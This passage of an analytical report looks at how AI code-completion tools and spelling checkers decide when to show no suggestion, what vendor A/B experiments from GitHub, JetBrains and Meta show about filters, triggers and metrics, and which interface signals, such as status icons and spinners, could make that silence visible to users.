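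Even so, the May and November releases look like real improvements, because users got about as many useful suggestions with far fewer interruptions. GitHub improved the quality of the suggestions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better decisions about when to show nothing. Users should have accepted more suggestions from a better model, but a more cautious tool may also have withheld some they would have accepted.

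GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally tuned Copilot to maximise acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks retained characters, which the previous section called retained text. A closing bracket adds little to this measure, and a long suggestion adds nothing if the user accepts it, reads it properly and then deletes it.

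JetBrains prefers the share of completed code, which is the number of characters that completion inserts divided by all the characters written. If the assistant withholds a line that the user would have accepted, the user types it by hand and the share falls. The share also adjusts for how much code each person writes, which a plain count of inserted characters doesn't.

Both measures score longer suggestions higher, whether or not the extra length is useful. An early version of GitHub's completion model learned to pad its suggestions with comments. Neither measure counts interruptions, so a team also needs to look at dismissals.

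### JetBrains' experiments

De Moor and colleagues tested JetBrains' filter in three programming languages and its trigger model in one. The table gives relative changes. Cancellations include pressing Escape and moving the cursor away.

| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the two groups | 151 and 127 | 111 and 94 | 95 and 62 | 1,740 and 1,771 |
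| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Cancellation rate | −36.7% | −15.5% (not significant) | −35.0% (not significant) | −4.5% |
| Share of completed code | −9.6% (not significant) | −14.0% (not significant) | −13.9% (not significant) | −2.4% |

The filter clearly raised the acceptance rate. Users also seem to have written 10% to 14% less of their code with completion. With so few people in each group, none of the three differences was statistically significant, but all three were decreases, the team's offline tests had predicted a loss, and de Moor and colleagues describe it as a drawback of the filter.

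JetBrains' *AI Code Completion*, an earlier post about the filter, reported more favorable results, with acceptance rates up about 50%, cancellations down about 40%, and the share of completed code steady. The post gives no figure for the change in that share, so it is hard to tell whether its findings differ from the later results. In experiments as small as those later ones, a drop of a tenth could easily look like no change.

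These numbers also give a rough idea of how much the filter hid. If accepted suggestions stayed the same length and people wrote the same amount of code, a 46.5% higher acceptance rate and a 9.6% lower share of completed code would mean that Java users saw about 38% fewer suggestions. The equivalent figures are 35% for Python and 42% for Kotlin. Hiding that many at random would have reduced acceptances by 35% to 42%, so the filter was fairly selective. The experiments also included some fixed rules, such as removing code that wouldn't compile, so the results aren't due to the filter model alone.

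The experiment with the trigger model was much larger, with more than 1,700 people in each group, and both groups kept the filter. The share of completed code fell by only 2.4%, but the fall was statistically significant. The larger fall had gone undetected in groups of around 100 people.

The trigger also saved less computing than expected. The team set it to block around 20% of the requests that reached it, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. If both figures are right, users must have produced about 8% more requests than before, since 80% of 108 is roughly 86. De Moor and colleagues conclude that people changed how they used completion, which created more opportunities for suggestions. One likely reason is that someone who doesn't get a whole line from the assistant has to type it, and pauses a few more times while typing.

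This is a problem for any test that replays old logs, including most of the tests in the section on filters. Replaying a log means assuming that the user would have paused next at the same point whatever the assistant had just displayed.

The conclusion from the Delft team's small trial also depends on how acceptance rate is defined. Their best filter blocked about a third of requests and left the acceptance rate almost unchanged at 1.4%. If the rates are shares of displayed suggestions, as the team's description implies, the filter lost about a third of the acceptances per request and did no better than hiding suggestions at random. If they are shares of all requests, it lost none. The other three filters had lower acceptance rates than no filter at all, with the simplest at 0.62%.

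### Copilot's experiments

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* gives margins of error for everything it measures, which makes its experiments the most informative of this group. In each one, the Microsoft teams split a small random sample of VS Code users evenly between the versions. Most of the experiments ran for at least a week.

The clearest result about silence, mentioned in the first section, comes from the rule that stops ignored ghost text from coming back as a next edit suggestion. Both groups had the same model and settings apart from this rule. The table shows the changes with their 95% margins of error.

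| | Change with the rule on |
|---|---|
| Dismissed suggestions | −22.4% ± 8.9 |
| Ignored suggestions | −5.8% ± 5.3 |
| Accepted suggestions | −1.5% ± 5.9 |
| Characters retained after 5 minutes | +2.0% ± 6.1 |
| Time to display | +4.3% ± 1.2 |

The result provides little evidence about filters in general, because the rule hides only suggestions that the user has already seen and ignored. These must be among the easiest suggestions to withhold correctly. It is much harder to decide which suggestions to hide when nobody has seen them.

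Another experiment shows why the teams count retained characters. When they first tried the unified model without adapting the editor to it, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (+2.9% ± 7.5) but kept less of the code. Retained characters after 30 seconds fell by 13.3% ± 7.5, and dismissals rose by 12.2%. With four changes to the editor, including the rule about ignored suggestions, the fall in retained characters shrank to 3.3% ± 5.7, and dismissals were 10.1% lower than with the previous system. The teams note that this drop in dismissals is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 12 measures they examined.

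An experiment can also be too small to give a clear result. The teams tried removing the 200-millisecond delay before stored suggestions appear, which some users might experience as a pointless pause. Suggestions arrived sooner, but dismissals changed by +14.4% ± 25.9, which could mean anything from a modest decrease to a large increase, and the teams kept the delay.

### Measuring how users misread silence

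None of these experiments can show what users conclude when nothing appears. A checker could leave the right sentences unmarked and still mislead a writer who assumes that every unmarked sentence is correct. To measure this effect, researchers need text with errors in known places.

Galletta's experiment with Word came close, but it compared only a working checker with no checker. Strong writers may have missed more unflagged errors because they took unmarked text to be correct, or because dealing with the red lines used up their attention. Adding a third group, who believed the checker was on when it was marking nothing, could separate these explanations.

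An experiment could go like this:

1. Researchers write a letter of about 60 sentences. They plant ten faults that the checker never marks in any group, such as "rolls" for "roles", and ten spelling mistakes that it marks when it is working.
2. They assign people at random to one of three groups: checker on, checker visibly off, or checker secretly failing.
3. Everyone edits the same letter, and the researchers count how many of the ten unmarked faults each person corrects. They also count correct sentences that people change for the worse, because someone who rewrites everything will fix a lot of faults by accident.
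4. Afterwards, people rate how sure they are that each of 20 sentences is now correct. Asking only at the end avoids putting them on their guard while they edit.

The ten faults look the same on screen in every group, so any difference in how many of them people find must come from the rest of the display or from what people believe about the checker. The table shows four patterns the results might follow, with invented figures for the share of unmarked faults that people correct.

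| Checker on | Visibly off | Secretly failing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | People ignore the checker's silence |
| 45% | 60% | 45% | People take silence for approval and don't notice the failure |
| 45% | 60% | 60% | The red lines distract people, or people notice that the checker has failed |
| 45% | 60% | 52% | A mixture of these |

The third pattern is ambiguous, so the researchers should also ask people at the end whether they thought the checker was working. It would help to test a second version in which the checker fails halfway through the letter, after people have seen it mark several mistakes. The researchers could then see how many unmarked paragraphs it takes before anyone becomes suspicious.

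Confidence ratings help show whether people realize they are missing faults, which a count of corrections can't. If people with the checker on correct 45% of the unmarked faults and are less sure of those sentences than the people who corrected 60%, they know roughly what they are missing. If they are just as sure, the lack of marks has misled them. If the group whose checker secretly fails is more confident than the group whose checker is visibly off, the extra confidence is unjustified, because neither group got any help.

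Researchers could also vary the reason for the silence. One planted fault might be a homophone that the checker can't detect, another a misspelled name that it has been set to ignore, and another a mistake in a paragraph marked as a foreign language, which it skips. In all three cases, the writer sees no suggestion. Half the participants could read a short description of these gaps beforehand. The description works if they check sentences in those three categories more carefully, but not the others. It fails if they only become more nervous about everything, or more trusting, as participants who watched the longer video about an AI writing assistant may have.

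The experiment would need more people than most earlier ones. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is a guess, each group would need about 45 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, and about 100 for a 10-point difference. Galletta's groups averaged about 16. The researchers would also have to deceive the group with the failing checker and explain the deception afterwards, which is a good reason to use an invented letter instead of anyone's real work.

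For code, the planted fault could be the outdated Python function call from the section on over-reliance, where the assistant proposes updates to only four of five calls. One group works with this assistant, a second with the assistant visibly off, and a third with an assistant that appears to be on but proposes nothing. The main measure is how often the fifth call is still wrong when the participant says the work is finished. For the third group, the researchers should also record how long people wait for a suggestion before making the changes themselves, since waiting can delay the work even when it causes no mistakes.

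A company could run a milder version with real users who had agreed to take part. Its checker would hold back a small random sample of its red lines for ten minutes, then display them. The company could measure what share of those mistakes writers fixed in the meantime, and compare it with the share of similar mistakes that people fixed in ten minutes with the checker switched off. If people with the checker on fixed a smaller share, that would be evidence from everyday writing that they rely on its silence. Each writer would see a few red lines ten minutes late, and a message sent before then would go out with the mistake in it unless the writer had caught it.

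## Ways to make silence visible

A Microsoft team once removed an alert with the message "The spelling check is complete." It seemed useless, because people could only click it away. According to Microsoft's *The spelling check is complete*, complaints began within hours, and the team soon restored the alert. People who had started a check by hand could no longer tell when it had finished, and some thought the program had broken or become very slow.

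Those people had asked for a check and were waiting for the result. An inline assistant works without being asked, so a message every time it shows nothing would be much less welcome. The table lists six signals that are more selective.

| Signal | What users could tell apart | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Status icon | A tool that is off, disconnected or blocked in this file, from one that is running | A glance, mostly when something seems wrong |
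| Progress indicator | A suggestion still on its way, from one that isn't coming | Movement near the cursor, and time spent waiting |
| Request key | A request the tool never sent, from one that produced nothing | A keystroke and a wait, for those who use it |
| Stated reason for a block | A rule, from low confidence or an empty answer | A short message for each block |
| Marks on checked text | Text the checker examined, from text it skipped | Permanent marks on the page |
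| General warning label | Nothing about any particular silence | One more line to read, until people stop noticing it |

### Status icons

Visual Studio, a separate product from VS Code, has a Copilot icon in its upper-right corner. Microsoft's *Install GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio* lists four states for the icon: active, inactive, unavailable and not installed. Copilot is inactive if, for example, the user hasn't signed in or has no subscription. It is unavailable if the network or server has failed or the plan has expired. A menu under the icon offers remedies, such as a sign-in link.

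A similar icon could be even more useful for a checker. In the earlier example of a checker that was off 30% of the time, the writer could see from an icon whether an unmarked sentence had a 4.5% chance of containing a fault (checker on) or a 10% chance (checker off). The writer could then save careful proofreading for when the checker was off.

The Copilot icon is least informative when it looks normal. Copilot counts as active once the user has signed in with an account that has access, so the icon would presumably look the same whether the model proposed no edit, its answer was out of date, or a filter removed the suggestion. A programmer who sees a normal icon and no suggestion may conclude that the model had nothing to offer, even if a rule blocked the suggestion.

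### CodeCompose's progress indicator

Meta's programmers were frustrated when they couldn't tell whether CodeCompose was about to show a multi-line suggestion. According to *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring*, a large suggestion could take more than two seconds to generate, and any keystroke in the meantime discarded it. Meta's engineers thought that people who knew a suggestion was coming could choose whether to wait for it or keep typing.

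They therefore added a small spinner beside the cursor. Software on the programmer's side first checks whether the cursor is in a suitable place for a multi-line suggestion, such as the end of a function. If it is, the editor displays the spinner until the request gets a response or the editor cancels it. If the spinner disappears without any code appearing, the programmer knows the wait is over but not why there was no suggestion. The request may have timed out, for instance, which happened to multi-line requests nearly twice as often as to single-line ones.

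Meta reports that the spinner made the wait feel shorter and increased the use of multi-line suggestions relative to single-line ones. It also reports that more suggestions reached the screen because people waited a little longer. These effects are plausible, but the paper gives no separate result for the spinner. The number of suggestions displayed per user fell when multi-line suggestions arrived in mid-June and was close to its original level by the end of August. During that time, Meta added the spinner but also cut the median delay for multi-line suggestions from 2,000 to 750 milliseconds. Speed alone could explain much of the recovery, since two of the speed improvements raised the number of displayed suggestions by 13% and 26% when tested separately.

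A spinner encourages people to wait, which makes sense only if the suggestion is long enough. Suppose half of all spinners lead to a displayed suggestion and users accept 29% of those, Meta's acceptance rate. If each spinner lasts 0.75 seconds, a programmer waits about 5 seconds for every accepted suggestion. If each lasts two seconds, the wait is about 14 seconds. At five characters a second, a 150-character suggestion takes 30 seconds to type, so either wait saves time, not counting the time spent reading. A 20-character suggestion takes only 4 seconds to type, which is a good reason to limit the spinner to multi-line suggestions.

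GitLab, which hosts code and has its own web editor, received a similar complaint in 2023. Its status icon showed whether suggestions were enabled, disabled or failing, but users found it hard to tell whether a suggestion was loading. GitLab's *Code suggestions* proposes a fourth icon for loading. An icon in the status bar is less distracting than a spinner at the cursor, but programmers have to look away from their code to see it.

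In October 2025, JetBrains' help page *Code completion* listed an optional indicator that turned the text cursor purple when the editor invoked completion, without adding anything to the screen. The December version still listed the option, but the September 2026 version doesn't list it or explain why it's gone.

Copilot reveals ghost text progressively, which may also show programmers that more is coming. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports an A/B experiment in which turning this off reduced accepted suggestions by 10.2% and displayed suggestions by 6.5%. The experiment shows that the way a suggestion appears can affect how often people accept it, but it doesn't show whether they understood the display as a sign of progress.

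### Requests by hand

VS Code and JetBrains' editors both let users request a suggestion manually, which can identify some causes of silence. A suggestion that appears only on request points to a metered connection or some other rule about when the tool sends automatic requests. If the manual request also returns nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because neither company explains in its documentation for inline suggestions whether a manual request bypasses the filters.

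JetBrains users can test for filtering by switching the completion policy from Focused to Creative. Focused, the default, applies strict filters, while Creative turns all filters off, according to the 2026 version of JetBrains' *Code completion*. If suggestions start to appear after the switch, the filters were probably hiding them. The user will also see more speculative and incomplete code.

A request key only helps people who think to use it. Before CodeCompose offered multi-line suggestions automatically, programmers could request one with a keyboard shortcut, but *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* reports that they rarely did. Pressing Tab repeatedly to accept one line at a time was a good alternative, because they could correct each line before the next, which made later suggestions more accurate.

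Programmers rarely used the shortcut, but they did use longer suggestions once CodeCompose offered them automatically. These made up only 16% of displayed suggestions but 42% of the characters that programmers accepted. Meta had also improved the model and the display by then, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, a company can't conclude from few manual requests that its tool is silent at the right times.

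The Delft team's data showed that people do make requests in other settings. In *Need Help?*, which tested a chat assistant with 65 students, participants used a visible request button an average of 1.7 times with one version and 2.9 times with another. A button may be easier to remember than a shortcut, but no experiment has compared the two for inline suggestions.

### Reasons for a block

A reason is most useful when it changes what the user should do next. If Copilot's service is temporarily limiting requests, the user sees an error message, and the VS Code help page advises waiting a few minutes. A user who has used up the free plan's monthly allowance has to pay or wait for the next month. If an administrator has excluded the file, the user can ask for a change to the rule. If the model had low confidence, the user can just keep typing.

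Copilot discloses exclusions, as described earlier, but the documentation for inline suggestions doesn't mention any notice for a blocked word or a filtered suggestion. VS Code's checklist for missing suggestions doesn't mention filters either, so a programmer who has ruled out everything on it has only the logs left to check.

Reading the logs can take effort. In December 2025, users of JetBrains' AI Assistant could search for a command that recorded a minute of completion activity. The procedure on the September 2026 help page has ten steps, including changing a hidden setting and restarting the editor. The user then copies the relevant entries and sends them to customer support. This may be acceptable for reporting a fault, but few people would do it to find out why one line stayed blank.

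### Marks on checked text and general warnings

A checker could draw a thin grey line, labelled "spelling only", in the margin beside every paragraph it has examined. Writers would then see if it had skipped a paragraph in another language, and the label would remind them that it can't catch "rolls" typed for "roles". Apple's phone keyboard, by contrast, marks only the words it has replaced.

The experiments described earlier give conflicting evidence about such marks. "TRUE" stamps removed the extra credibility people gave unstamped false headlines, but people missed more simulated cancers when a tool displayed an all-clear on mammograms it hadn't flagged. The results probably differ because the "TRUE" stamps were always right, while the tool's all-clear was sometimes wrong. A spelling checker's all-clear would also sometimes be wrong, so its mark should show what it checked without suggesting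 that the text is correct. Writers might still take the grey line for approval, and only testing can show whether they do.

A general warning such as "This checker may miss errors" is easier to add but probably has little effect. In a study by Pennycook and colleagues, participants were more willing to share unstamped false headlines even when given a similar explanation. A general warning also doesn't help the writer decide which paragraph to reread.

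### Feeling informed and judging well

Most of the evidence for these signals in programming concerns how people feel about a tool or how much they use it. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 computer science students work with three versions of a programming agent. One version responded only to requests, while the other two also offered help and edited code unprompted. One of those two also showed its own cursor and a bubble with messages such as "Thinking...", and let students attach chats to particular lines. The table shows the students' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

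| Version | Felt disrupted | Felt aware of the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Responds only to requests | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Proactive, without visible cues | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Proactive, with visible cues and attached chats | 3.8 | 5.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, the cues and attached chats reduced disruption and improved awareness. The ratings differed in that direction, but neither difference between the two proactive versions was statistically significant. Students finished their tasks in about the same time with all three versions. Eight students said the agent's visible presence made them more aware of what it was doing, while four found it distracting.

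Even a clear improvement in these ratings wouldn't show that the students judged the agent's behaviour more accurately. To test that, researchers could stop the session at random moments, ask whether the agent was working, waiting or disconnected, and compare the answers with its logs. For a spinner, they could measure how often programmers wait when a suggestion is coming and how often they carry on working when none is coming. No published experiment appears to have done either with an inline assistant.

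### The cost of announcing silence

A tool that notifies users every time it shows nothing would bring back the interruptions that silence is meant to prevent. Sun and colleagues' filter notifies the programmer about each blocked request, which would have meant a notification for one request in five at the setting they tested.

Notices that tell users when an assistant has nothing to show could take more time to read than the suggestions save overall. In JetBrains' figures, the assistant displays 31 suggestions per 100 model calls, and users accept 10 of them. With the reading and typing times from earlier examples, users spend 93 seconds reading the suggestions and save 120 seconds of typing, for a gain of 27 seconds. If each of the 69 calls that display nothing produced a notice that took half a second to read, the notices would take about 35 seconds, more than the 27 seconds gained.

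People would probably learn to ignore such notices. When a block of code was finished, the agents tested by Pu and colleagues often just acknowledged it and asked whether the student needed more help. Students ignored about half of the agents' responses to finished blocks. In *Need Help?*, 90% of participants preferred a proactive assistant to an ordinary chatbot, but only 47% did when it made suggestions more often. Yet one participant wanted reassurance: "if everything was good, then tell me that everything is good."

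Disclosing failures and many blocks takes much less of the programmer's time because these conditions last. A broken connection affects every pause until it is fixed, and an excluded file affects every pause while the programmer works in it, so one change of icon can explain hundreds of silences. Low confidence varies from one pause to the next and usually calls for no action. Blocks that affect only a single suggestion are probably rare enough to announce each time. If one call in 100 produced a half-second notice, the 27-second gain would shrink only to 26.5 seconds.

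This still leaves out suggestions hidden by a filter that is too strict for a particular user. A possible model is a VS Code setting that keeps next edit suggestions collapsed and shows only a small arrow in the margin when one is available, according to the VS Code documentation. An assistant could use a similar arrow for suggestions just below its display threshold, though each arrow would still take some attention.

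A count in the status menu would be less intrusive, because users would see it only when they opened the menu. A programmer who found that the filter had hidden 200 suggestions that day and shown five would have good reason to try a looser setting.
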